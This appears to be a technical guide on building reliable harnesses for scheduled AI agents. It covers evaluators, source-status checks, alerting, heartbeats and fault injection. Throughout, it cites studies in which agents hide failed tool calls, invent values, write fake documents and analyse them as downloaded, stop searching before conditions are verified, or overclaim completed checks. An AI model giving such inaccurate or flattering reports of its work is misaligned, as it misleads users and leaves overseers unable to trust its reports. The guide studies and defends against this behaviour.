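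The rubric counts a page as dead if the site blocks automated visitors. This is sensible for a research brief because it makes the writer find a source that readers can open. The same rule would be wrong for a check that has no substitute, such as looking up a refund in the provider's trial environment. If that environment is down, the verdict should be "not checked".

The evaluator should attach the provider's record and the database row to its verdict on the refund endpoint. For the slide deck, it should name the slide and quote the cut-off words.

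The evaluator can also overclaim, for example by reporting that it opened all six sources when it opened only four. The harness should keep an event log for the evaluator too, and change a verdict to "not checked" if the log contains no matching tool call.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that this kind of grading improved task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. Planning on a gain of that size would be unwise, because Anthropic sells the service and "up to" describes the best case.

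### When to leave it out

An evaluator makes little sense for a criterion that a script can check, or for an agent that rarely fails. Ma and colleagues list scores for 17 game tasks, each done by two models with and without their system. In eight of these 34 comparisons, the single agent scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and seven of those eight scores were lower with the full system, mostly by less than 0.1. This doesn't prove that the extra agents did harm, since very high scores tend to fall on a second attempt anyway, but there was little left for them to improve. The large gains came where the single agent had nearly failed.

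A rough calculation can help show whether an evaluator is worth its cost. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 and catches half of the faulty jobs, and each missed fault costs $200 to fix. If 5% of jobs are faulty, the evaluator saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $200, or $5 per job, which just covers its cost. At 2% it loses money, and at 20% it saves four times what it costs. False rejections raise the break-even point because each one adds the cost of another round of work on a job that was already fine.

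The builder needs to estimate how often the agent's finished work contains faults, and can't get that from the agent's own reports. Checking the state of 50 finished jobs by hand gives a rough figure. The figure applies only to that model and that kind of work, so the check is worth repeating when either changes. An evaluator may be justified even if the agent is usually right, as with a refund endpoint, where one undetected fault can affect every customer who returns part of an order.

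## Recurring research when a source stops working

When an agent writes a research brief every Monday, a source that worked last week may not work this week. The agent finishes the brief either way, so a reader who sees "the regulator published nothing new" can't tell whether that's true or the harness failed to read the regulator's page.

### Four causes of "nothing new this week"

| What happened | What the website returns | What the agent receives |
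|---|---|---|
| The regulator published nothing | The normal page, with only old items | An empty list |
| The site now requires a login | A login form, with code 200, which means the request succeeded | An empty list, or the text of the form |
| The site has a new layout | The full page, with the news where the extraction program doesn't look | An empty list |
| A cache (a store of saved copies) answers in place of the site | Last week's page | An empty list, after the harness removes items it has already reported |

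The agent can receive the same empty list in all four cases, so even a careful agent can't tell them apart. It can still fill two pages from the other eleven sources, and it may know a lot about the regulator from its training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which leading models mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and did badly when a question went beyond their knowledge. The agent can therefore write a paragraph on the regulator's usual concerns that reads well but contains no news.

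Jeffries found that fuller tool output reduced unsupported claims, and the status attached to a reply also affects them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues asked agents for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable every time. The main analysis covers 688 questions and one model, gemini-2.5-flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if the agent gave a value that the tool's reply couldn't support or gave a false reason for refusing.

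When a reply was useless, the agent answered dishonestly about 19% of the time if the reply's status was "ok" and never if it was "error".

| What a reply marked "ok" contained | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A reply that broke off before the value | 3.5% |

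The 8.1% for empty replies probably understates the risk for a research brief, because an empty list is a valid answer to "What did the regulator publish?", while an empty reply clearly doesn't answer a question about a balance.

As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues required the agent to begin its answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and told it which replies counted as failures. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% of the total. When an agent left the line out, it made up an answer almost half the time, so a harness should treat a missing line as a warning.

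Every tool call in this benchmark failed, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would write "FAILED" about a source that works. For the brief, it is better for the harness to detect the failure and pass it to the agent as an error. Sethi and colleagues also suggest this but haven't tested it.

### Broken tools, missing files and decoys

Agents sometimes report dishonestly even after an explicit error message. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that the models couldn't complete as instructed, such as answering a question from an attached file or downloading a document and analysing it. The researchers broke or removed the tools, supplied a file without the necessary information, or named a document that didn't exist.

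"Upward deception" here means a final report that makes the task look more successful than it was, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. An agent that guessed or substituted another file counted as honest if it said so.

| Obstacle | What the agent did without saying so | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tools were broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
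| The file lacked the information | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) to 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Used the similar file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) to 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There was no download tool | Hid the failed download | 72.1% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 97.5% (two models) |
| There was no download tool | Wrote a fake copy of the document | 22.3% | 5% (two models) to 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
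| The document didn't exist | Hid the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) to 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| The document didn't exist | Wrote a fake copy of the document | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

The logs show that agents often had evidence of failure. In one task, the agent couldn't find a drug's dose in its material but still gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. In the worst cases, agents wrote a medical record or policy report themselves, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it as if they had downloaded it.

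GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so its rate for nonexistent documents is zero. It still hid 72.5% of the failed downloads when the download tool was missing.

Guo and colleagues also report how often agents made up an answer when the second task depended on the missing document. The averages are 97% and 90%, but these figures only make sense as a share of the runs in which the agent had already hidden the failure, not of all runs.

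All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The researchers also blocked the obvious ways around each obstacle, so these rates apply to tasks where something has already gone wrong, not to ordinary work.

They then changed the instructions for three of the models. The table shows how often agents left a failure unreported before and after each change.

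| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Remove the task that followed the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| Remove hints about the document's content | 90% → 90% | 90% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70% |
| Forbid guessing and ask for a report of any problem | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

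Without the second task, the rate of fake files stayed level for one model and rose by about five or six percentage points for the other two.

In slides for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Guo and colleagues add a test that gave the agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tools were broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. Silent use of the similar file hardly changed, falling from 52.5% to 45%. The slides don't name the model.

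The research brief has a fixed format, and the agent has to write something after fetching the sources. Both features made agents less likely to report a failure. A simple precaution is to have ordinary code fetch all twelve sources before the agent starts. An explicit instruction to report gaps is also worth including, but it isn't enough on its own, because failures were still hidden in 25% to 50% of cases.

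### Searches that stop too early

An agent that searches for itself may also stop before it has covered everything. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 215 questions whose answers each had to meet at least three separate conditions. One question asked which rabbi had worked for both a particular congregation in Philadelphia and another in Connecticut. The agent chose a man who had led the Connecticut congregation but had never worked for the Philadelphia one. His name appeared near that congregation's in search results, in connection with a wedding.

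A language model followed each search and recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent seemed to believe they did. An answer was "underverified" if at least one condition lacked support, even if the answer was right. Between 52% and 95% of answers were underverified, depending on the agent. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, 19% of answers were correct but underverified.

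Ko and colleagues found four patterns, which can occur together:

- The agent states that a condition holds without any evidence.
- It overlooks evidence that a condition doesn't hold.
- It repeats similar searches, learns nothing new and gives up.
- It stops without ever looking into one of the conditions.

Their remedy, LiveLedger, updates a list of the conditions after each search and shows the agent which ones have evidence. They compared it with a reminder, shown whenever the agent tried to finish, to check all the conditions.

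| Agent | Underverified answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b with the reminder | 52.9% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b with LiveLedger | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.8% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b with LiveLedger | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with LiveLedger | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Most of the drop of 26.5 percentage points for the largest model came from the reminder. gpt-oss-120b both kept the ledger and judged whether the answers were verified, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The rise in correct answers is better evidence for LiveLedger because a different model graded them. The ledger also shortened the searches, while the reminder added about 27 turns on average.

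*HALT* (2026) takes the decision to stop away from the agent. A separate model compares each retrieved sentence with a list of claims the answer needs, and by default the search ends only when every claim has a match. The research brief can use a similar rule, but a site that is down all day can't produce a match, so the harness should let the agent start writing once every source has a status, even if it is "not read".

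### Six checks for each source

The harness can determine most of these statuses with a few lines of code for each source.

| Check | What the harness does | A fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reached | Requests the page and records the response code and final address | The site is down |
| 2. Authentic content | Looks for text that only the real page contains, and for a password field | A login form with a success code |
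| 3. Parsed | Confirms that the extraction program found the news list, and that each item has a title and a date | A new layout |
| 4. Fresh | Checks the age of the copy it received | A cached page |
| 5. Plausible volume | Compares the number of new items with earlier weeks | A program that finds only some of the items |
| 6. Known record found | Looks for an item that should be there, such as last week's newest | A filter that hides older items |

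The order of the checks matters because each result depends on the ones before it. For example, a count of zero from a login form is no evidence about the regulator. After the first failure, the harness should mark the remaining checks "not checked".

For the third check, the extraction program has to return different results for finding a list with no new items and failing to find the list. Many simple programs return an empty result in both cases. Fixing this would be enough to reveal the regulator's redesign.

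For the fourth check, the harness should request an uncached copy and look at the `Age` header, where many caches record how long they have held the page. Some pages also show when they were last updated. The date of the newest item isn't enough, because it will also be old if the source hasn't published anything recently.

Finding the known record shows that every step from the website to the list of items works. If the source is a searchable database, the harness can run a query with a known answer. But a cached copy will also contain an old record, so the freshness check is still necessary.

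Reference data can go out of date as well. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes an agent that answered questions about health insurance claims. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates among heart failure patients. The agent used an old list of diagnosis codes, included patients from the wrong insurance plan and started the count a year too early. The query ran without an error and the number looked reasonable, so the project's end-to-end evaluation missed all three mistakes.

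Thoughtworks recommends writing down what must be true of each part of such a system, how to measure it, how much deviation is acceptable, who owns it, and what happens when it fails. Its article promotes the firm's own method, but the list suits a source well. The entry for the regulator's page could require a copy less than a day old, name the analyst who maintains the extraction program, and have the harness mark the source "not read" if the copy is older.

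### How surprising is a week with no items?

The volume check needs a threshold. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when items arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ items a week, the chance of getting none in a given week is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718.

| Average items a week | Chance of none | A quiet week happens about once in |
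|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 57 years |
| 6 | 0.25% | 8 years |
| 3 | 5% | 20 weeks |
| 1 | 37% | 3 weeks |

A zero from a source that averages six items a week should trigger an alert. Even if all twelve sources had that average, chance would cause only about three false alerts every two years. A source that averages one item a week will have about 19 empty weeks a year, so a single zero is weak evidence that it has stopped working. Six empty weeks in a row would be as surprising as one empty week from the busier source, but by then the brief would have had a gap for more than a month, so a quiet source needs a known test record to reveal a failure sooner.

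The meaning of a zero also depends on how often sources break. Suppose a source fails silently in 1% of weeks and returns nothing when it does. For the source that averages six items, the chance that a zero means a failure is:

```
0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025) = 80%
```

For the source that averages one item, the same calculation gives less than 3%.

The model can also set limits for other counts. A source that averages six items a week should return one or none in 1.7% of weeks, and fourteen or more in 0.4%. A count that high may mean that the extraction program has started listing everything twice. The check is weak at detecting partial losses. If the program loses half of the items and returns three, the count looks normal, because a working source would return three or fewer in 15% of weeks.

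Real publishers often don't fit the model. A regulator that publishes 24 decisions in one week and nothing for the next three averages six a week, but it has no new items in 75% of weeks, not the 0.25% expected under the model. Holidays, elections and seasonal reports also break the assumption of a steady rate. If the average includes weeks when the source was already broken, it will be too low, which makes a zero look less surprising than it is.

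A quick test is to compare the average with the variance, which measures how much the counts vary from week to week. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution. If the variance is several times the average, counting how often the source has really had an empty week, or comparing whole months, is better. But a year of records can't confirm a figure as small as 0.25%, because even 52 weeks without a zero only make it likely that empty weeks occur less than about 6% of the time.

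### The cases England lost in 2020

A partial loss of this kind happened in England in 2020, with no AI involved. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests, about 15 to 20% of all cases in that period, failed to reach the contact-tracing system on time. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, explain that an Excel spreadsheet had reached its row limit and cut off the remaining cases.

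Public Health England (PHE, 2020) said it identified the problem overnight on 2 October, in the process that transferred laboratory results to its reporting dashboards. Everyone who tested positive had received their own result as normal. But according to the NCRC, a Johns Hopkins project that reviewed coronavirus research, tracers didn't immediately identify or notify about 48,000 of their close contacts.

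A check for zeros would not have caught the problem, because thousands of cases still arrived every day. On 2 October, the dashboard reported 6,968 cases and left out 4,786, according to the Strathspey Herald. In a growing epidemic, 6,968 could easily look plausible beside the figures from earlier days. Searching for a known case might also have missed the problem if that case was near the top of the spreadsheet.

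Comparing the number of results the laboratories had sent with the number of rows loaded would have caught the loss, as long as the results were counted before they went into the spreadsheet. The same comparison works for the research brief. If a website shows "14 results" and the extraction program returns ten, the harness should report four missing items. This would also catch a tool that fetches only the first 20 documents, like the one Jeffries tested.

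### The status table

The harness should give the agent the results of these checks in a table and print the same table in the brief. Here are five of the twelve rows for Monday, 26 November.

| Source | Status | Last good read | New items (usual) | What the brief may say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Trade journal | Read | 26 November | 5 (6) | Report the items |
| 5. Court register | Read, known record found | 26 November | 0 (1) | "No new cases this week" |
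| 7. Regulator's news page | Not read: news list not found | 12 November | Unknown (8) | The gap notice only |
| 9. Statistics office | Partly read: 10 of 14 items | 19 November | 10 (12) | Report the items and the gap |
| 11. Licence register | Old copy: site down | 19 November | Unknown (1) | Use the old data with its date |

"No new items" is acceptable only for a source that has passed all the checks. For source 7, the harness can supply the sentence itself:

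> We have been unable to read source 7, the regulator's news page, since 12 November. This brief omits anything it published after that date.

The date should be that of the last successful read, not the first failed one, because anything the regulator published in the week before the harness detected the failure on 19 November is missing too. "Some sources were unavailable" is too vague because readers can't tell which subjects to look up elsewhere.

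The harness should insert this notice above the agent's text, as it does with a coverage statement, so that the agent can't shorten it or leave it out. The harness can then search the brief for the regulator's name and flag any sentence that says the regulator published nothing. It should also alert whoever can repair the extraction program.

A site that is down shouldn't excuse the agent's own mistakes. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, labels a result "unverifiable" when the only problem is that the grader can't open the cited page. If the answer also lacks a required citation, it labels the result "incorrect". The same distinction should apply to a brief. An uncited claim about the regulator is a fault in the brief, whether or not the regulator's site is working.

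### Substitutes and last week's data

Sometimes another source can replace the one that failed. The person who commissions the brief should approve a list of substitutes in advance, and the harness should choose from it. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents that chose for themselves used the wrong file without saying so in more than half of the decoy tasks.

Whether a substitute source is acceptable depends on the claim. A newspaper report can support the claim that the regulator fined a bank, but not that the regulator did nothing else, because newspapers cover only some of its decisions. The regulator's email bulletin could support both claims if it lists everything on the news page, which somebody can check by comparing the bulletin with the page for a few past weeks.

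Last week's data is acceptable for facts that change slowly, such as the number of licensed banks, but it can't show what happened this week. Prices and interest rates can be out of date within hours, so it is better to leave them blank.

| Fallback | Label in the brief |
|---|---|
| The regulator's email bulletin | "From the regulator's email bulletin. We have been unable to read its news page since 12 November." |
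| A newspaper report | "Reported by a newspaper. We have not seen the regulator's decision." |
| An old copy of the licence register | "214 licensed banks as of 19 November. The register was offline on 26 November." |

The label belongs beside the claim because readers may copy one paragraph into another document without the status table. The original source should also keep the status "not read" while the substitute is in use. Otherwise the alert will stop, and nobody will repair the extraction program. It also helps to set an end date, perhaps four weeks out, when a person has to renew the substitute or drop the source.

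When the regulator's page works again, the harness should fetch everything published since 12 November, not only the latest week. It should label the late items, or readers will think the regulator was unusually busy. England's dashboard labelled the missing cases it added to its totals for 3 and 4 October 2020. A note gave the number of extra cases and their test dates, and described the two daily totals as "artificially high". The harness should also leave the late items out of that week's count when it updates the average for the volume check.

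## Alerts that someone will act on

The gap notice tells readers that the brief is missing source 7, but most of them can't repair the extraction program. The harness could also write "news list not found" to its event log on 19 November, but that entry would help only someone who already suspected a problem and opened the log to find out when it began. The harness therefore has to report each failure to a person or program that can act on it.

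### Three destinations for a failure

| Destination | Failures that belong there | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the agent or harness for another attempt | Those it may be able to fix during the run, such as a failed test, a cut-off line on a slide or a request that timed out | Three attempts in total, or fewer if the same error comes back unchanged |
| The delivered report | Those that affect what readers can conclude, such as an unread source or an unchecked criterion | Always include them, even if a person has received an alert |
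| A person | Those that need a repair, a password, money or a decision | Send one alert per fault, to a named person |

A failure may need to be reported in more than one place. The failure of source 7, for example, belongs in both the brief and an alert to the analyst. The limit of three attempts is a reasonable starting point, but no measurements show that it is the best limit.

Retrying won't fix some errors, such as a wrong password. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for an open-source agent program, lists fixes that stop scheduled jobs from retrying after permanent billing failures. Other actions are dangerous to repeat. If a refund request times out, the provider may have paid the refund anyway, so the harness should check whether it was paid before trying again.

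Retries can also hide a lasting fault. Suppose half of all requests to the court register fail at random. If the harness makes up to three attempts per run, all three fail in only 12.5% of runs (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so a daily job would report a problem about once every eight days. The harness should log every attempt and count how often the first one fails. If a source has needed a second attempt in five of the last ten runs, a person should look at it even if every run eventually succeeded. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* likewise recommends checking a system's internal records for failures that retries hide.

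### Heartbeats for jobs that never start

A job that never started can't report its own failure. The computer may be asleep, a login may have expired, or someone may have paused the schedule. A monitor on another machine has to raise the alert if the job doesn't send a signal by a set time.

Suppose the research brief starts at 06:00 on Monday and its readers open it at 09:00.

| Time | What happens |
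|---|---|
| 06:00 | The scheduler starts the job, and the harness fetches the twelve sources |
| 06:08 | The agent starts writing |
| 06:17 | The harness checks that the brief has today's date, a status for every source and a notice for every gap |
| 06:20 | The harness saves the brief to the shared folder and reads it back |
| 06:21 | The harness sends the heartbeat, with the date and run number |
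| 06:30 | The monitor looks for today's heartbeat and alerts the analyst if it isn't there |

The analyst then has two and a half hours to start the job by hand or warn the readers. If a check fails at 06:17, the harness should send an explicit failure signal immediately, so nobody has to wait for the deadline. If the brief has a correct gap notice, the job should still send its heartbeat, because it has delivered what it could and the broken source has its own alert.

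The deadline has to allow for normal delays. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cloud tasks scheduled exactly on the hour can start several minutes late. Custom schedules for these tasks also use UTC unless they name a time zone, so a job set for 06:00 in London during the winter will start at 07:00 in the summer. A monitor that uses local time will then raise a false alarm every week.

The heartbeat should depend on checked output, not on the process ending. The history for Anthropic's cloud tasks labels a run "Succeeded" if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, whether or not the agent did the work. With the default network settings, these tasks can reach only a list of approved addresses, mostly for software development. A request to the regulator's page would probably fail with an error, but the run could still be labeled "Succeeded", and a heartbeat based on that label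 would still arrive every Monday.

A shell script can make the heartbeat conditional in four lines:

```sh
python write_brief.py &&
python check_brief.py &&
python confirm_delivery.py &&
curl --fail "$HEARTBEAT_URL"
```

The `&&` runs each command only if the one before it exited with code zero. With a semicolon instead, the script would send the heartbeat even after a failed check. The checking program must therefore return a nonzero code when it can't run one of its checks.

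The monitor can also fail. Sentry, which sells a monitoring service of this kind, deactivates all monitors at the start of a billing period if the customer's budget doesn't cover them. If a job has had only missed, late or failed signals for 14 days, Sentry sends an email about it, and after another 14 days it mutes the monitor. Muting reduces noise, but it also stops alerts about a fault that everyone has ignored for a month.

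The word "heartbeat" has another meaning in some agent products. OpenAI's *Automations* uses it for a recurring call that wakes the agent in an existing conversation, and OpenClaw uses it similarly. Such a call starts work but doesn't tell anyone that the work is finished.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The harness can check the sources every day, which gives the analyst time to repair a broken one before Monday. But daily checks produce more false alarms. With twelve sources and a 1% daily chance of a false alarm for each, there will be 0.12 false alarms a day on average, or one about every eight days. At 5%, there will be 0.6 a day, or about four a week.

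Suppose a source breaks about once every 60 days. In that time, the 1% check produces about 7 false alerts and the 5% check produces 36. An analyst who receives 36 false alerts for every real one will soon stop opening them. Even with the 1% check, only about one alert in eight is real.

Waiting for two alarms in a row greatly reduces false alerts if the false alarms are independent. The 1% check then produces a false alert less than once in two years, and the 5% check about once a month. The real improvement will be smaller because a public holiday can make the number of new items low on both days. Waiting also delays alerts by a day, which is reasonable for uncertain signs such as an unusual count. When the extraction program can't find the news list at all, the harness should send the alert at once.

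By default, OpenClaw sends an alert after a job fails twice in a row, then waits at least an hour before sending another about the same job. This works well for an hourly job. But if a weekly brief fails on 19 November, the first alert would not come until 26 November, so the builder should lower the threshold to one failure.

### What happens when there are too many alerts

Google describes a case from Bigtable, its internal database service. The team's performance target used the average speed of requests, which depended heavily on the slowest 5% of requests. The system emailed engineers as performance approached the limit and paged the engineer on duty when performance crossed it. Engineers spent much of their time sorting through alerts and often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the target, which gave the engineers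 time to repair the underlying faults.

Google gives no figures for this case, so we can't tell from it how many false alerts a team can receive before people start to ignore them. The closest measured evidence is the code-review study by He and colleagues, in which human review didn't keep up with the growing number of pull requests. That study covers pull requests rather than alerts, though, and the company had also added automated reviews.

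Google advises paging an engineer only for problems that are urgent, require some thought and can be acted on. An engineer can respond with urgency only a few times a day. If the response is always the same, a program should do it. Google also warns against alerting someone just because something looks odd, and prefers alerts about what users experience to alerts about possible causes. For the research brief, "no brief by 06:30" should trigger an urgent message, while "the statistics office returned 10 of 14 items" can go in the status table.

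Google considers email alerts of little value because people rarely read them, and recommends a dashboard for less urgent problems. For a small team, the brief itself may be a better place to report these problems, because somebody already reads it every Monday.

An alert for a missing heartbeat is worth keeping even if it rarely fires, although Google suggests considering for removal any alert that fires rarely, for instance less than once a quarter. The heartbeat alert may not fire for a year because the job is reliable, but without it nothing would detect the first Monday without a brief.

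### A budget for reviewing runs

People may also have to read runs that look suspicious, and we can estimate how many from Advani's figures. The tau2-bench data contain 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, so about 7% of apparent successes are false. The table shows what happens if staff read only the runs the classifier ranks as most suspicious.

| Runs read out of 100 | False successes found | False successes left among the rest |
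|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 0.8 |

Staff who read ten runs chosen at random would find fewer than one false success. But the benefit of reading more runs falls quickly. Staff find one false success for every 1.4 runs they read in the first five, and one for about every eight between the tenth and the twentieth.

If reviewers can read only ten runs, about one in 45 of the rest is still a false success, so the harness should label all unread runs "not checked" rather than "passed".

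The estimate leaves out 361 failed runs whose closing messages were ambiguous. If all of those were false claims, 11 of every 100 apparent successes would be false. The estimate also assumes that the builder has labelled runs from the same kind of work. Even then, the results may be worse on new tasks, because the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks, while the figures behind the table imply about 0.91.

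The estimate also assumes that the person recognises every false success, which requires looking at the database. If a script can query the database, it may as well check all 100 runs.

### What an alert should contain

A message that reads "Research job: error in step 3" leaves the analyst to find out what happened and whether it matters. This is a more useful alert for the regulator's page:

```
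FAILED     Source 7, regulator's news page: news list not found
SINCE      Found 19 Nov, 06:05. Last good read 12 Nov
AFFECTS    Today's brief: no regulator news after 12 Nov
EVIDENCE   Page loads (code 200), no list found. Log entry 4182,
           with a saved copy of the page
NEXT       Analyst: update the extraction program by Friday
CLOSES     When the harness finds the list and the known record
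```

The "since" line includes the last good read, as the gap notice does. The evidence should link directly to the log entry.

If the analyst doesn't acknowledge the alert within a working day, it should go to a second person rather than repeat at every check. Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, sends a single alert for a misconfigured scheduled job instead of one each time the job is due. It also blocks the run before calling a model, so the broken job uses no tokens.

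The harness should close the alert only when the check that opened it passes on a new run. If an agent or the analyst could close it by declaring the program fixed, they could declare success too early, as with any other task. If the regulator has permanently shut the page, the analyst can instead close the alert by removing the source from the brief and recording why. The closing record should also note whether the alert was a false alarm. After a few months, the builder can use these notes to calculate the actual false-alarm rate and adjust the thresholds.

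### What scheduled-agent products do

Several products now run agents on a schedule, and their documentation describes quite different treatment of failures.

| Product | If a run fails | If a run doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud tasks | The history marks it "Error" | After the GitHub connection lapses, the service skips runs for up to 72 hours, then turns the task off |
| Claude desktop app, local tasks | The user can open the run's session to see what happened | The history gives the reason, and the app makes one catch-up run |
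| ChatGPT, scheduled tasks | The documentation doesn't explain | The task may have paused, for example while waiting for approval |
| Codex, automations (May 2026) | The documentation describes no alert | The app has to be running for work on a local project |
| OpenClaw | It alerts after two failures in a row and turns a recurring job off after ten | It makes up missed runs at startup, but by default doesn't count skipped runs towards an alert |

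The 72-hour limit can cause a weekly job to miss a second run. If the GitHub connection has lapsed by Monday morning, the task will be off by Thursday. Someone who reconnects GitHub on Friday but doesn't turn the task back on will miss the next brief too. Anthropic's page describes no notification for the lapsed connection or for the task being turned off.

The desktop app skips a run if the computer is asleep. According to Anthropic, when the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days, runs once for the most recently missed time and discards the other missed runs. An agent told to summarise "the last 24 hours" would leave out most of a missed week, so the prompt should cover everything since the last successful run.

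OpenClaw keeps the most useful history of the five because it records separately whether the job ran, whether it delivered its result and whether the whole request is complete. A job that writes a brief but can't send it doesn't count as complete unless the user has made delivery optional.

In some products, a missing alert can mean either that there is no news or that nothing ran. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks that notify the user when they find a relevant change. Codex automatically archives runs with nothing to report. Nous Research lists three reasons a Hermes Agent job may deliver nothing: delivery failed, the job produced no output, or the agent used a marker to stay silent deliberately.

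In a bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Scheduled task paused automaticaly*, a user describes a daily task that checked a website and reported its status. The task repeatedly paused itself with the message "Too many unread executions", although the user says they read the result in the chat every day. This is one person's account, but anyone relying on such a task would need to notice that a report hadn't arrived.

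The built-in alerts also depend on the system that runs the job. If OpenClaw runs on a laptop and the laptop is off, it can't send an alert about the missed run. An outside monitor is therefore still necessary, and it doesn't need any support from OpenClaw. A small script on another machine can look in the shared folder at 06:30 for a brief with today's date, run the same checks on it and alert the analyst if the brief is missing or fails a check.

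## Testing the harness with deliberate faults

The outside monitor may send no alerts for a year because every brief arrives on time, or because its script stopped running in the first week. A builder can find out which by holding back one brief and checking whether an alert arrives. Fault injection also works for completion gates, coverage statements and gap notices. Most of these tests take minutes, whereas waiting for a natural failure may take months.

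### One fault at a time

1. List the ways something could fool the harness. For each check, write down what would let it pass although the work isn't done. Someone other than the author of the check should add to the list, because authors tend to think of faults that their checks already cover. For the tests in *Bounded Loops*, five models wrote faults after seeing only the purpose of each job.
2. Run the job several times without a fault. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a single clean run for comparison, a builder would blame the fault for ordinary variation.
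3. Inject one fault in a copy of the system, and change nothing else. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that holds every tool reply constant except one.
4. Confirm that the fault took effect. When Kraishan removed a tool, the agent called that tool in only 71% of trials. The others say nothing about the fault, and counting them as successes would flatter the harness.
5. Run the agent, check the resulting state, and record separately whether the final report, the gate and an alert showed the fault. A gate can stop bad work while the report still calls it finished.
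6. Repair the harness and run the identical fault again.

The first round of tests can use a fixed script in place of a model, as the test project in *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) does. For the refund endpoint, one script can do nothing and report "Done, all tests pass", and another can delete the code before reporting the same. The second is worth trying because some checks pass when there is nothing to check. *Bounded Loops* reports 47 such checks in its own project's code, which had already passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports it recognized, so it never examined invented cases cited to any other report.

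### Eight faults for the three cases

| Job | Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A tool returns success without acting | Put a program in front of the provider's trial environment that answers "refunded" and forwards nothing | Criterion 1 fails because the provider holds no refund |
| Refund | The suite skips a test | Change the test runner's settings, not the test file | Criterion 5 is "not checked" |
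| Refund | The trial environment is down | Block its address | Criteria 1 to 4 are "not checked" |
| Slides | A font is missing | Remove it from the machine that makes the images | The font check names it |
| Slides | The image program doesn't start | Rename the program | The visual criteria are "not checked" |
| Slides | A figure is wrong | Change one number on slide four after the agent finishes | The comparison with the spreadsheet fails |
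| Brief | A source is stale | Serve last week's copy of the regulator's page | The status table says "old copy", and the brief doesn't say "no news" |
| Brief | The job never starts | Turn off the schedule for one Monday | The monitor alerts the analyst at 06:30 |

Varying how long a fault lasts also helps. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses permanent faults, faults that occur once and faults that come and go. If the regulator's page fails once, a retry should fix it without alerting anyone, but if it fails all day, the analyst should get one alert.

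### Loud and quiet faults

Tests that inject only crashes and error messages will make agents look better at noticing faults than they are. Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. An instruction to check each result made no difference to the two models that received it, which detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

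Iannillo and colleagues used 57,240 discussion threads about public tools for agents to estimate how common each kind of fault is. Of the failures they could classify for their tests, 71% produced an explicit error and 19% silently returned wrong content. People can't report a fault they haven't noticed, so the real share of silent faults may be higher.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the first fault in the table on an airline simulation. The tool confirmed a change to a reservation without making it. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation. GPT-5.6-luna read the reservation back every time before relying on it, and the fault misled it in one of 29 runs. DeepSeek-v4-pro never read the reservation back, and the fault misled it in all 30 runs.

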